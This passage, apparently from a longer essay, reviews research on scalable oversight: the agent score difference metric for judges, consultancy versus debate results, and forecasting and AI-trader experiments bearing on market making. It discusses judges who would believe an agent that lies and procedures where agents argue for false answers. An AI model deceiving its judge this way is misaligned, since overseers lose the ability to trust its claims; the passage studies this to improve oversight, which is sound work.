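*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong way to compare such procedures. A judge who believes everything an agent says can be highly accurate, as in the consultancies where the AI chose which answer to defend, but would have believed the agent just as readily if it had lied.

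Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD. Let pT be the probability the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true one, and pL the probability when it argues for the false one. Then

ASD = ln pT − ln pL

If pT is 0.8 and pL is 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero, so the agent has no incentive to be honest.

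Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their version, based on the Brier score, simplifies to 2(pT − pL), so it can't exceed 2.

| Procedure | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge works alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument from the agent | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

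The judge had the whole problem every time, so its much worse results after talking to a consultant were due to poor judgment. Debate had a modest advantage over the judge working alone, and the test used only one judge model. The paper mentions market making but does not test it.

The ASD measures what a procedure and a judge achieve together, so it can't separate missing evidence from poor judgment. The consultant in the earlier example shows the judge one supporting passage out of five, if there is one. With an ideal judge, who allows for this selection, the average ASD on the logarithmic version is 0.60. With the same consultant and passages, but a judge who reports 70% after seeing a passage and 50% after seeing none, the average is only 0.06. A judge who already knows the answer will produce a high ASD without learning anything from the agent.

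### The nearest experiments

There is very little evidence on market making. No published experiment seems to have used a person as the evaluator or trained models with Hubinger's rewards. By comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* alone reports five experiments on debate, with a total of 507 people. A few experiments have tested parts of market making.

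In one exploratory project, people forecast the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in nonfiction books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. The forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and earned more the further they outperformed the group's combined forecast. They didn't know which claims she would investigate, so they had a reason to work on all of them. She later picked eight of the claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

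The combined forecast of 19 people, most of them already interested in forecasting, had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that turns out to be true. The evaluator's own initial estimates scored about −4, equivalent to giving about 6%. The forecasters therefore predicted her later opinion much better than she did, though at an estimated 120% of the cost of asking her. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question.

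These scores measure how well the forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions, not whether she was right about history. The forecasters also influenced her, because she read their sources and reasoning before reaching her conclusions, although the organizers had removed their predictions and opinions. She saw the predictions only afterward and changed none of her answers. A second group, recruited through an online work platform, also scored about −4. They may have been worse forecasters, but part of their error may have been due to missing evidence, since nobody had told them whose opinion they were predicting.

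In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three AI models predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictors saw the questions and a short description of each model, but not its answers. They were right 79.1% of the time when they only predicted and 81.5% when they also bet an imaginary currency, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). But the size of the bets was informative, as predictions with the largest bets were right 99% of the time and those with the smallest 74%.

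Bets of this kind don't reveal exact probabilities, because at even odds a predictor that wants as many coins as possible should bet the maximum on its surest predictions and almost nothing on the others. The predictors also made poor use of what they learned. Anyone who always expected the four strongest models to be right and the two weakest to be wrong would have scored 86%. The predictors couldn't have known this at the start, but Todasco gave them the results after each round of 25 questions. By the last round, those that placed bets had reached 87%, and the others 82%.

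Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, studied markets in which the evidence was divided among three AI traders. Each received private information, and together their information settled a yes-or-no question. They traded shares that paid out according to the true answer, so unlike Hubinger's arguer they had no evaluator to persuade. In theory, perfectly rational traders should learn from one another's trades until the price reflects the true answer. In 1,772 markets, the median price of the winning share was almost $1 on the two easier kinds of puzzle, $0.73 on a harder kind and $0.50 on the hardest, which is no better than a guess. Letting the traders post messages didn't help, partly because they kept much of their information to themselves.

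Since the combined evidence was enough to answer every question, the failures came from how the traders used and shared it. Some traders may still have judged well, because even an ideal trader could learn little from others whose trades didn't reflect what they knew. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than earlier models on the three easier kinds of puzzle but failed about as often on the hardest. Their failures were less severe, because prices tended to stay near $0.50 where the earlier models had been confidently wrong.
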